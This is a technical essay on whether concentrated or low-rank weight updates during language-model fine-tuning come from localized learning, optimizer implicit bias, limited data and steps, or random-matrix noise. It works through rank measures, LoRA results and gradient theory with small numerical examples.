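# Whether low-rank weight updates reflect localized structure or optimizer implicit bias

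## What a low-rank update is and the rival explanations for it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as answers to instructions or worked math problems. Most of what a network has learned is stored in its weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which its layers multiply their inputs. Fine-tuning changes these numbers. The weight update, ΔW, is the fine-tuned weight matrix minus the same matrix before fine-tuning.

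A weight update can contain millions of numbers, yet a few patterns of change in it are often stronger than the rest. One explanation is that the network learned something compact, which produced these patterns. Another is that they would have appeared whatever the network learned. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error, and this procedure may itself favour a few patterns. Little data and few training steps may also produce them. So may the choice of measure, since even a random matrix has some directions stronger than others.

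Much of the interest comes from alignment training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and respect human preferences. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, this training mostly teaches a style of answering. Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* that, if so, one might expect the training to make a small, structured change to the weights. Several groups have looked for such a change by measuring the rank of the weight update ΔW, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the update.

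### Taking an update apart

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and fine-tuning changes its weights like this:

$$W_{\text{before}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.20\\-0.10&0.40\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{after}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.51&0.23\\-0.07&0.41\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0.03\\0.03&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiply this ΔW by the input (1, 1) and the result is (0.04, 0.04), which points the same way and is 0.04 times as long. Multiply it by (1, −1) and the result is (−0.02, 0.02), which points the opposite way and is 0.02 times as long. Those two input-output pairs make up the whole matrix:

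$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.02\\0.02&0.02\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.01&0.01\\0.01&-0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of input-output pairs. For the update, this is $\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where each $v_i$ is an input vector of length one, $u_i$ is the corresponding output vector, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. The input vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output vectors. Each pair is called a singular direction. The number of singular directions equals the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, though some may have strength zero.

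The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Here the energy is 0.0020, and the stronger direction holds 0.0016 of it, or 80%. Keeping only that direction leaves an error of 0.0004, and no other matrix with a single direction comes closer to ΔW. More generally, the best approximation with *k* directions keeps the *k* strongest, and its error is the energy of the rest. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces this theorem to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936. Because of it, people look at the top of the spectrum (the list of singular values, largest first) when they want a short description of an update.

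### Six measures that disagree

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is almost uninformative for real updates, because even slight noise makes every singular value nonzero. Researchers therefore use measures that give small singular values little or no weight, but these measures can give very different values for the same matrix.

A hypothetical 100 × 100 update has two strong directions, with singular values 10 and 8, and a tail of 98 directions with singular value 1 each. Its energy, the sum of the squared singular values, is 100 + 64 + 98 = 262. Direction *i* has a share $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ of the energy and a share $q_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ of the summed singular values.

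| Measure | Rule | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of singular values above zero | 100 |
| Threshold count | number of singular values at least 1% of the largest | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | $\exp(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i)$ | 82.4 |
| Energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 74 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 4.8 |
| Stable rank | $1/p_1$, total energy over that of the strongest direction | 2.6 |

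This update is full rank by the threshold count, but its stable rank is between two and three. Both are correct. The two strong directions hold 63% of the energy, so they almost entirely determine the stable rank, while reaching 90% takes another 72 directions from the tail. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 1% to 20% of the largest singular value reduces the count from 100 to 2.

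The entropy effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* as a real-valued extension of the whole-number rank. It uses the singular values rather than their squares, which gives the tail more weight. In the example, the two strong directions account for only 16% of the sum of the singular values.

Altaf relates several of these measures through one formula, $R_\alpha=(\sum_i p_i^\alpha)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, the exponential of the Rényi entropy. Setting α to 0 counts the nonzero directions, setting it to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it go to infinity gives the stable rank. As α grows, the strongest directions count for more, and the value falls or stays the same. A stable rank lower than the other measures therefore follows from the formula and is not evidence about fine-tuning. Interpreting a measured value requires a noise baseline,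 which is the value the same measure takes on a random matrix of the same shape.

Real updates look something like the invented one. Altaf fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on 10,000 instruction examples. Averaged over 168 weight matrices, the threshold count was 97% of its highest possible value, the entropy effective rank 82%, the energy rank 54%, the participation ratio 38% and the stable rank just under 10%. "Concentrated" describes such an update better than "low-rank". An update is concentrated when its strongest directions hold far more energy than those of a random matrix of the same shape, whatever its exact rank.

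### Where the low-rank hypothesis came from

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta popularised the idea that fine-tuning needs few dimensions. They wanted to know why a few thousand examples are enough to tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Using a method from Li and colleagues (2018), they froze the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector *z* of *d* numbers, which a fixed random projection *P* maps to a change in all the parameters, so that $\theta=\theta_0+P(z)$. The intrinsic dimension, $d_{90}$, is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, $d_{90}$ was 207 on a paraphrase recognition task with about 3,700 training examples and 774 on a similar task with 363,000.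 Larger models tended to need fewer dimensions.

ΔW can have full rank even when the intrinsic dimension is 207, because the projection spreads each trained number over all the parameters. Even *d* = 1 would generally give every weight matrix a full-rank update. Aghajanyan and colleagues also noted that nobody had yet shown that ordinary gradient descent stays within such a small space, although they thought experiments suggested that it does.

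In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to matrices, hypothesising that the change in weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank". The training method they built on this hypothesis, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original matrix and trains an update ΔW = BA. Because *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, the update's rank cannot exceed *r*. In GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, a square weight matrix has about 151 million entries, but a rank-one update to it needs only 24,576 trained numbers.

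Hu and colleagues found that very small ranks worked when they adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3's attention layers (the parts that move information between positions in a text). On translating questions into database queries, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%, a difference within the run-to-run variation of half a point. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 91.3% and 91.4%. Only the strongest direction overlapped substantially between a rank-8 run and a rank-64 run, and they suspected that the other directions were mostly noise from training. They suggested from these results that ΔW itself could have a very small intrinsic rank. They did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, such as one in a language other than the one used for pretraining.

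### Why the success of LoRA leaves the question open

The matrices in those comparisons all came from LoRA runs, which cap the rank before training begins. The comparisons show that a good low-rank update exists and that training can find it when restricted to low rank. They don't show what happens in full fine-tuning, where every entry can change independently and the rank has no limit.

Suppose a single linear layer must correct its output by a vector *e* on one input *x*, so that the update has to satisfy ΔW*x* = *e*. The rank-one matrix $e x^\top/\|x\|^2$ satisfies this, but so does its sum with any matrix that sends *x* to zero, and that sum can have full rank. Showing that the rank-one update works therefore doesn't show which of the infinitely many solutions unconstrained training would reach.

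Later work has strengthened the case that low-rank updates are sufficient. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could store. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones, rank 1 was enough. The paper attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt for right or wrong, supply 320,000 bits, while the model's rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters.

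In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further, testing how little change is enough to improve a model's reasoning. They trained as few as 13 numbers, using fixed random matrices to turn them into updates along the strongest singular directions of the existing weights. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on a set of school-level word problems, while supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. Part of the gain may come from how the model was evaluated, since another table in the paper, with a baseline from a different group, puts the model at 88.2% before training.

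In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama-2-7B on computer code with all weights free. Already at their earliest checkpoint, the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the energy of ΔW was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. They rightly concluded that low-rank solutions may well exist, but that full fine-tuning does not typically find them. They added that reconstructing ΔW may take more directions than performing the task.

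*LoRA vs Full Fine-Tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods produced different updates even at similar accuracy on six text-classification tasks, so the difference is not limited to hard cases such as code, where LoRA does worse. Full fine-tuning gave updates with a much higher entropy effective rank, even when LoRA's rank cap was as high as the matrix allowed. LoRA also added strong new directions unlike any in the pretrained weights, which full fine-tuning almost never did. The product form BA evidently shapes the update independently of the rank cap, so a LoRA update is weak evidence about what unconstrained training does.

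### Three claims under one name

"Fine-tuning is low-rank" can mean that ΔW has low rank, that training moves along few directions over time, or that a low-rank update would be enough. The evidence above shows that the first and third claims differ. The second claim, about movement over time, needs its own definition.

To measure the trajectory rank of a weight matrix, researchers save its weights at many training steps, flatten each update into a vector, and stack the vectors as rows of a new matrix. The trajectory rank is the rank of this new matrix, and it is independent of the rank of ΔW. If every step adds the same full-rank matrix *G*, the weights move along a straight line, so the trajectory rank is 1 while ΔW has full rank. If instead the update at step *t* is $a b_t^\top$, with *a* fixed and $b_t$ changing, ΔW has rank 1 throughout training, but the trajectory rank is the number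 of linearly independent directions among the $b_t$.

Training can move the weights along only a few directions without ΔW having low rank, though the two are easily confused. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies mostly along the few directions in which the error surface curves most sharply, and that these directions change slowly. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies RLVR, which is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It stacks updates over training steps and finds that one direction per weight matrix preserves nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The paper states this finding as "RLVR updates are low-rank", but that one direction, reshaped into a matrix, can have any rank.

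### The rival explanations

Suppose that a full fine-tuning run has produced a concentrated ΔW. At least four things could have caused it.

The update may be low-rank because the network learned something simple. If a task only requires the model to detect one feature of the input and respond to it in one way, the update needs only a few pairs of input and output directions, and most of its energy will be in those pairs. If this explanation is right, the strongest directions should produce the new behaviour. They should also differ from the strongest directions in a matched control, which is a fine-tuning run with the same model, optimizer and amount of training but without the content under study.

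Low-rank updates may instead come from the training method's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit the data equally well, even though nothing explicitly requires it. Balzano and colleagues show plots for four kinds of network in which gradient descent changes only a small share of the singular values in the second-to-last layer and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Those networks started from random weights, so the plots apply to fine-tuning a pretrained network only by analogy. The theory is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between their weight matrices. If implicit bias is the cause, training on the same data with a different optimizer should produce an update with a different structure.

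Training on few texts for few steps could also produce a low-rank update. Each position in each training text contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, and a small run adds up few of these terms. If this explanation is right, more data should raise the rank.

There may also be nothing to explain, because random matrices have unequal singular values too. The stable rank of a square random matrix is only about a quarter of the number of rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 1,024, so a stable rank of 1,000 in an update of that size is close to what pure noise would give.

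These explanations do not exclude one another. In the earlier example, a layer had to correct its output by *e* on the single input *x*. With squared error, every gradient is some vector times $x^\top$, so gradient descent arrives at exactly $e x^\top/\|x\|^2$ and ΔW has rank one. All three explanations apply to this update: it encodes only what the layer had to learn, gradient descent leads to it rather than to any of the infinitely many other solutions, and it has rank one because there was one example. Asking which of the three is *the* cause therefore makes no sense here. In a real model, one can still ask how the concentration changes when only the data, the optimizer or the content changes.

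### What "localized" can mean

Those who take a concentrated update as a sign of learning often call the change localized, a word with at least three senses. A change is localized in directions when a few singular directions hold much of the energy of ΔW, in layers when some layers change a great deal and others hardly at all, and in function when one behaviour changes and the rest stay the same.

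None of these implies the others. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined released models after reinforcement learning or preference training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed beyond a small tolerance. In the models whose layers they compared, the changes were spread about evenly across all layers except the small normalization layers, rather than localized in a few. The updates whose rank they measured averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. An update can change few entries and still have high rank because sparsity and low rank are different properties. A large matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is mostly zeros but has full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has no zeros and has rank one. Rank only counts directions, so their figure doesn't show how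 much of the energy is in the strongest ones.

Function is the hardest of the three to infer from a spectrum. A single strong direction might trigger one narrow behavior or shift the tone of everything the model writes, and its singular value would look the same either way. Evidence about function has to come from running the model, for instance with that direction removed.

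## How data, tokens and training steps limit the rank

Training on very little data can only produce a low-rank update, whatever the network learns, because a gradient computed from ten tokens (words or pieces of words) has rank at most ten. This limit matters only for very small edits. A softer limit matters more often because the inputs to a layer tend to resemble one another, so their contributions to the gradient add up along a common direction.

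### One outer product per token

Take a layer that turns the input vector $x_i$ of token *i* into the output $z_i=Wx_i$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, gives each token an error vector $\delta_i=\partial L/\partial z_i$, which holds the rate at which the loss *L* changes with each entry of the output. The weight in row *a* and column *b* affects only entry *a* of the output, in proportion to entry *b* of the input. Its derivative is therefore $\sum_i \delta_i[a]\,x_i[b]$, and for the whole matrix

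$$G=\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i x_i^\top .$$

A weight matrix's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, and each outer product (a column multiplied by a row) has rank one. The rank of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the ranks, so *n* tokens give a gradient of rank at most *n*. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound and notes that linearly dependent inputs or errors lower the rank further. In the edits it studies, the loss depends only on the prediction after the last token of a single prompt. Only that token then has a nonzero error in the model's last MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately), so the gradient there has rank one.

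Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient at every step. After *T* steps with $n_t$ tokens in step *t*,

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{rank}(G_t)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}n_t .$$

Repeating text still raises this bound if earlier layers are also training, because the same tokens reach the layer as slightly different vectors each time. If only this layer trains, its inputs stay fixed, so the rank of ΔW cannot exceed the number of tokens in the dataset. Other optimizers loosen these limits. Adam rescales each entry separately, which can turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step, and Muon evens out the strengths of the update's directions.

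Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model that Altaf fine-tuned, has a width of 896, and most of its matrices have a maximum rank of 896. The bound is very restrictive for a ten-token edit, where each gradient has rank at most 10 and the update has rank at most 890 even after 89 steps. Altaf used 16 sequences of up to 512 tokens per step, or at most 8,192 tokens. Instruction examples are short, so the average was about 2,800 tokens, which is still about three times the model's width. The bound therefore allows full rank after a single step, and Altaf's run took 1,840 steps, so the bound cannot explain why a few directions of the update were so much stronger than the rest.

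### How a shared mean produces a strong direction

Suppose a layer receives two tokens with inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their errors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The errors are perpendicular, so the two tokens call for unrelated corrections. The gradient is nevertheless almost rank one:

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}10&1\\10&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\10&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

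The first matrix has energy 200 and the second has energy 2, so one direction holds 99% of the energy. That direction comes from (10, 0), the part that the two inputs share.

In general, let μ be the mean of the inputs and $r_i=x_i-\mu$ what is left of each. Then

$$G=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i\Big)\mu^\top+\sum_i\delta_i r_i^\top .$$

The first term always has rank one, and its size depends on how the errors add up. If the errors have mean zero and are independent of one another and of the inputs, the term's expected share of the gradient's energy is $\|\mu\|^2$ divided by the average of $\|x_i\|^2$, which is the mean's share of the inputs' energy. So if the mean carries a third of the inputs' energy, about a third of the gradient's energy lies in one direction and its stable rank is about three or less, even when there is nothing to learn. The share is larger if the errors point in similar directions,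 and the term disappears if they cancel exactly.

The sum of the errors is also the gradient that would go to a bias, a constant vector added to the layer's output. A weight change along μ acts much like a bias, since it shifts the output for every token by nearly the same amount. This shift can affect what the model writes. But the input side of the change comes from the mean of the activations (the vectors passing through the network), which hardly depends on the task, so a strong direction of this kind would appear in fine-tuning on almost anything.

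*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025), a theoretical paper on two-layer networks, finds that one gradient can contain both a direction set by the inputs and a direction that depends on the task. The paper considers input data that is spread out except for one strong direction, called a spike. Two rank-one terms then dominate the gradient. One aligns with the spike. The other aligns with a combination of the rest of the data and the network's remaining errors, so it depends on what the network still has to learn. The activation function, scaling and regularization (penalties or noise added to training) all shift the balance between the two terms, so the stronger one need not be the one that depends on the task.

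### Measured activations and errors

Activations in real networks have this uneven structure, partly because many activation functions never output negative numbers. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative inputs with zero. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its outputs have a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5, so the mean accounts for 1/π of the energy, or 32%. The stable rank of such a layer's activations is therefore at most about three, however wide the layer is.

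*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) proves bounds of this kind for several idealized networks, including transformers with random starting weights. In transformers, token frequency also limits the stable rank. A token that makes up 5% of the text puts 5% of the first layer's input energy in a single direction, so the stable rank there is at most 20. In a small language model of the NanoGPT family, the stable rank of the MLP activations stayed far below its maximum of 3,072 throughout training.

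*Transforming Rank* (2026) compares activation functions in networks with random weights and finds that the activations have a strong mean direction unless the function's outputs average to zero, in which case they have none. The measured stable rank was within 6% of the value given by the paper's formula. The error vectors passed backwards had no similar common direction at the start of training, because the contributions of different layers were uncorrelated. This argument assumes that the layers' weights are independent, so it may fail for a pretrained model, whose layers were trained together.

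*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) measured the gradient for the logits, a language model's scores for each token in its vocabulary. The gradient's rank grew quickly with the number of texts in the batch and approached the vocabulary size. Reconstructing the gradient almost perfectly took up to 30,000 directions, though relatively few of them held 50 to 70% of the signal. The output matrix then compresses the gradient to the model's width, which removes 95 to 99% of its norm and moves much of the rest into weak, noise-like components. The logits alone are therefore unlikely to give the errors that reach earlier layers a dominant direction, and the case for a strong direction that does not depend on the task rests mainly on the inputs.

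This predicts that the strongest input directions of ΔW should lie near the mean activation and be similar across tasks. Altaf's comparisons of updates from different datasets do not test this prediction because they use only the strongest output directions.

Uneven activations alone do not force the update to have low rank. In *DiaBlo*, Gurses, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train only square or rectangular blocks along the diagonal of each weight matrix. They prove that for a linear layer with squared error and inputs of rank *r*, this fits the data as well as training the full matrix, provided each block spans at least *r* inputs. With 4,096 inputs and outputs and *r* = 64, that allows 64 blocks of 64 × 64, and the resulting update can have rank 4,096. Plain gradient descent on the full matrix would fit the same data with an update of rank at most 64. Both updates fit the data, so the low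 rank of the gradient descent update comes partly from the training method. In practice, Llama2-7B averaged 83.5% on eight commonsense tests both when Gurses and colleagues trained 0.52% of its parameters in blocks and when others trained all of them.

### Why few steps leave an update concentrated

The number of steps affects the update's effective rank even where the token bound allows full rank. In a linear layer with squared error, gradient descent corrects each input direction at a speed proportional to the activation energy along it. Suppose there are 100 input directions, one with 100 times the activation energy of each of the others, and all need a correction of the same size, each towards a different output. If the learning rate is set so that a single step fully corrects the strong direction, that step closes only 1% of the gap in each of the other 99.

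| Steps | Share of the update's energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| fully trained | 1% |

After a few steps, the update is almost rank one, so the change would look compact to someone who stopped there and examined the spectrum. The finished update has no dominant direction, because the task required equally large changes in all 100 directions.

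Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove a related result for simplified models with random features. Soon after training starts, the gradient spreads over a number of directions that grows with the size of the model, while the activations stay concentrated. They measure this spread by the nuclear rank, $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, and also find it large in their NanoGPT runs. A gradient with a large nuclear rank can still have a dominant direction, because the measure gives much weight to the small singular values. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 8 and 98 ones has a stable rank of 2.6 but a nuclear rank of 51.

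If short training is part of the cause, longer training on more data should make real updates less concentrated. Altaf's runs on Python code allow a rough test. Training with 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens and steps raised the stable rank, as a share of the maximum, from 9.4% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 3.4% to 4.2% for SmolLM2-360M, another small model. A second run with a new seed and new data changed these figures by about 0.1 points for Qwen and at most 0.03 for SmolLM2, so the increase is real. But it is small compared with the remaining gap to random matrices of the same shapes, which have stable ranks of 44% and 35%. Since tokens and steps rose together, we can't tell from this test which mattered. The runs also used a variant of Adam, to which the calculation above does not strictly apply.

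### What the bottleneck-rank theorem proves

Another theoretical approach is to count the independent numbers that determine the training loss. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, consider a network in which one matrix can change by *T* while everything else stays frozen. If the columns of *H* are the inputs that reach this matrix during training, *T* affects the loss only through the product *TH*. The bottleneck rank *d* is the number of independent numbers in *TH*, which equals the number of outputs times the rank of *H*.

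Their theorem adds a penalty to the loss, a multiple of the trace norm, which is the sum of the singular values. For every best solution of this penalized problem, there is an equally good one that gives the same outputs on the training data and has a rank *r* with

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}\le d .$$

The left-hand side is the number of free entries in a symmetric *r* × *r* matrix. Roughly, when a solution has more free entries than there are numbers to preserve, one can shift the entries without changing any of those numbers until one direction reaches zero strength. This lowers the rank by one, and one can repeat it until the inequality holds.

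An earlier theorem by Jang and colleagues (2024) has the same form. According to Nguyen-Chi and colleagues, its *d* is the number of training examples times the number of outputs per example, and its proof treats the network as linear in its weights, which is accurate only for small weight changes. With 100 examples and one output each, *d* is 100. A solution of rank 13 then exists, because 13 × 14 / 2 = 91 is below 100, while 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 is above it.

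The newer theorem doesn't need the linear approximation, but its bound is weak for an ordinary layer. Suppose each of the 100 examples supplies one input vector to a layer with 896 outputs. Then *d* is 89,600 and the theorem allows a rank of up to 422. A simpler argument gives a bound of 100. Only the part of the update that acts on the space spanned by the 100 inputs affects the training outputs, so the rest can be deleted without changing those outputs or raising the trace norm. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their general bound can be loose, and they use similar deletions to get tighter bounds for attention. These bounds depend on the width of an attention head, the rank of its inputs and the number of tokens. With thousands of tokens, the head's width will often be the smallest of the three, and it limits the rank even without these bounds.

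The theorem proves that a low-rank optimum exists when the objective includes a trace-norm penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, and Altaf's updates were concentrated even though the runs did not use weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. LoRA with weight decay on its two thin matrices is closer to the theorem, because that penalty amounts to a trace-norm penalty on their product. Even there, the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an optimum. It helps explain why capping the rank in LoRA may not worsen the result, but it gives no reason to expect low-rank updates from full fine-tuning.

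### One edited fact against ten

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) report the clearest experiment on how rank grows with the amount to be learned. They trained a 31-million-parameter language model from scratch on invented facts, each linking a subject, a relationship and an object. The model learned six facts about each of 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy. They then changed some of these facts by full fine-tuning and counted how many singular directions of ΔW were needed to capture 95% of it. The maximum was 256.

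Changing one fact took fewer than 40 directions, especially in the MLP layers. Changing ten facts took many more, especially in the MLPs. Making the model "forget" a relationship by giving the same answer for every subject also took many more.

The token bound does not explain the low figure for one fact. The training set for a single edit mixed 250 copies of the new fact with about 625 other sentences, so it had thousands of tokens for matrices only 256 wide. The data probably still limited the rank, but less strictly, because copies of one sentence contribute nearly the same outer products and the model already knew most of the other facts, so their errors were small.

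The experiment cannot show that more content leads to higher rank, because ten edits also meant ten times as much training. The training set for ten edits was ten single-edit sets joined together, and the model went through it once. A run on one edit with ten times as much training would separate the effect of content from the effect of training.

Two of the results count against a simple link between an edit's content and the rank of its update. Changing ten facts from the same old answer to the same new one also produced a high-rank update, though LoRA made the same edits successfully with a rank of 32. Forgetting a relationship only requires the model to always give the same answer, yet it produced a high-rank update and cut the model's accuracy on other facts to between 70 and 80%. Full fine-tuning evidently did not find the simplest change that would have worked.

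Iofinova and Alistarh also varied how many of the model's six blocks (its repeated groups of attention and MLP layers) could train, while keeping the facts to be learned the same. For a single edit this made little difference, with the rank rising by up to 27% when only one block trained. For larger changes, training fewer blocks lowered the rank, in some cases to a tenth. They suggest that a model with more trainable blocks spreads its changes out, perhaps partly by overfitting to the unrelated facts in the training set.

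### Few bits do not mean low rank

Rewards carry so little information that reinforcement learning seems to need only low-rank updates, which is a different argument for low rank. Thinking Machines estimate that reinforcement learning absorbs about a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning when attempts run to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained on 5.3 million attempts, so at one bit per attempt it received at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce this training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that some people also infer that reinforcement learning can only bring out behaviors the model already has.

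The capacity argument is sound, though limited, and its estimates of how much the model learns are if anything too high. In Thinking Machines' runs, the model learned nothing from a problem when all 32 attempts succeeded or all failed, because the method compares each reward with the average for that problem. On a larger set of harder math problems, LoRAs of different ranks and full fine-tuning again learned at almost the same pace.

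But information and rank are different quantities. Take any full-rank matrix *M* and let one reward decide whether to add *M* or subtract it. The update then carries one bit and has full rank. Actual reinforcement learning does something similar. The gradient from one attempt is

$$G=A\sum_t\delta_t x_t^\top ,$$

where *A* is the reward compared with the average, and the sum runs over the tokens of the attempt. One number multiplies thousands of outer products, so a single attempt of 1,000 tokens can already give a full-rank gradient in a layer 896 wide. Much of this is noise from the particular words the model happened to choose. It tells the model nothing about the task, yet it still raises the rank.

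In their 13-parameter experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems with four attempts each, three times over, which gives 90,000 rewards and at most 90,000 bits of information. That is more than 400 times the 208 bits that thirteen 16-bit numbers can store, so the limit on information from rewards cannot be why such a small update was enough. Morris and colleagues propose instead that when a model keeps making new attempts, the features that go with a high reward add up, while irrelevant ones cancel out. In their account, supervised training has to store every feature of a worked solution because the solution doesn't show which ones matter. Raising the number of trained parameters from 13 to 120 added four points of accuracy with reinforcement learning but only one with supervised training, which fits this account.

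Even this extreme case is not direct evidence about rank, because the number of trained parameters, like the intrinsic dimension, does not determine the rank of the update. In the released models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, where rank was unconstrained, reinforcement learning produced updates of nearly full rank.

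## What has been proved about gradient descent and low rank

Gradient descent can reach a low-rank update simply because fitting the training data requires no higher rank. This happens in a single linear layer with fewer training examples than input features, where the final update has the lowest rank that can fit the data. Theorems showing that gradient descent itself tends towards low rank mostly concern a different case, in which the trained matrix is a product of other matrices and training starts near zero. Fine-tuning starts from large pretrained weights, which removes most of this tendency.

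### One linear layer with few examples

Suppose a linear layer with *d* inputs has to fit *n* examples, where *n* is smaller than *d*. Let the columns of *X* be the input vectors and the columns of *Y* the target outputs, and assume the input vectors are linearly independent. If the pretrained weights are $W_0$, fine-tuning has to remove the residual $E=Y-W_0X$.

For squared error, the gradient at every step is $(WX-Y)X^\top$. The accumulated update therefore always has the form $\Delta W=ZX^\top$ for some matrix *Z*. Balzano and colleagues show this for a layer with one output, whatever its starting weights, and the same holds for each row of a larger matrix. Once training has removed all the errors, $\Delta W X=E$, which leaves only one possibility:

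$$\Delta W=E\,(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The rank of this update equals the rank of *E*. It can't be higher, because *E* is a factor of the product, and it can't be lower, because multiplying ΔW by *X* gives *E*. The second argument applies to every update that fits the data, so none of them has a lower rank.

Of all the updates that fit, ΔW also has the least energy and the smallest trace norm, as well as the lowest rank. If *D* is any other fitting update, then $\Delta W=DP$, where the projection $P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ removes the part of a vector that lies outside the span of the training inputs, and multiplying by a projection cannot increase any singular value. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) proves the result about energy for training that starts from zero, and adds that momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each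 step, leads to the same solution.

For example, take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their outputs need corrections of (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every fitting update has the form

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&a\\1&2&b\end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent leaves *a* and *b* at zero, because the third input is zero in both examples and its weights never receive a gradient. The resulting update has rank one, whereas a solution with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0 has rank two. If the second correction is (2, −2) instead, every update that fits both examples has rank two, including the one that gradient descent finds.

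Low rank here comes from the data. Gradient descent needs no tendency towards it, as long as it changes nothing for inputs that are absent from training. The data can lower the rank either because there are few examples or because the examples need similar corrections. If a hundred examples need unrelated corrections, the update has rank 100 only because there are a hundred of them. If they all need the same correction, the update has rank one, and its low rank does reflect something the layer had to learn.

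These results concern exact rank and size, not concentration. In the rank-two version of the example, the gradient descent update has a stable rank of 1.25. Setting *a* to 100 would still fit the data and lower the stable rank to almost 1, but gradient descent does not produce that update.

When the training inputs span all *d* dimensions, the squared-error problem has only one best update, so implicit bias cannot affect which update gradient descent converges to. Altaf's runs trained layers mostly 896 wide on thousands of tokens per step. If implicit bias shaped those updates, it must have done so through something the single-layer model lacks, such as the interaction between layers, or because training stopped before converging.

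### Matrix completion, where many ranks fit

To study implicit bias separately from the limits set by the data, researchers use problems that matrices of very different ranks can solve. The standard one is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. A small case is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&?\end{pmatrix}.$$

Any value of the missing entry is consistent with the three known entries. The matrix has rank one if that value is 1 and rank two otherwise. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, starting from zero, leaves the missing entry at 0 because its gradient is always zero. The result has the smallest sum of squared entries of all solutions, but its rank is two. Gradient descent on a single matrix therefore has no general tendency towards low rank.

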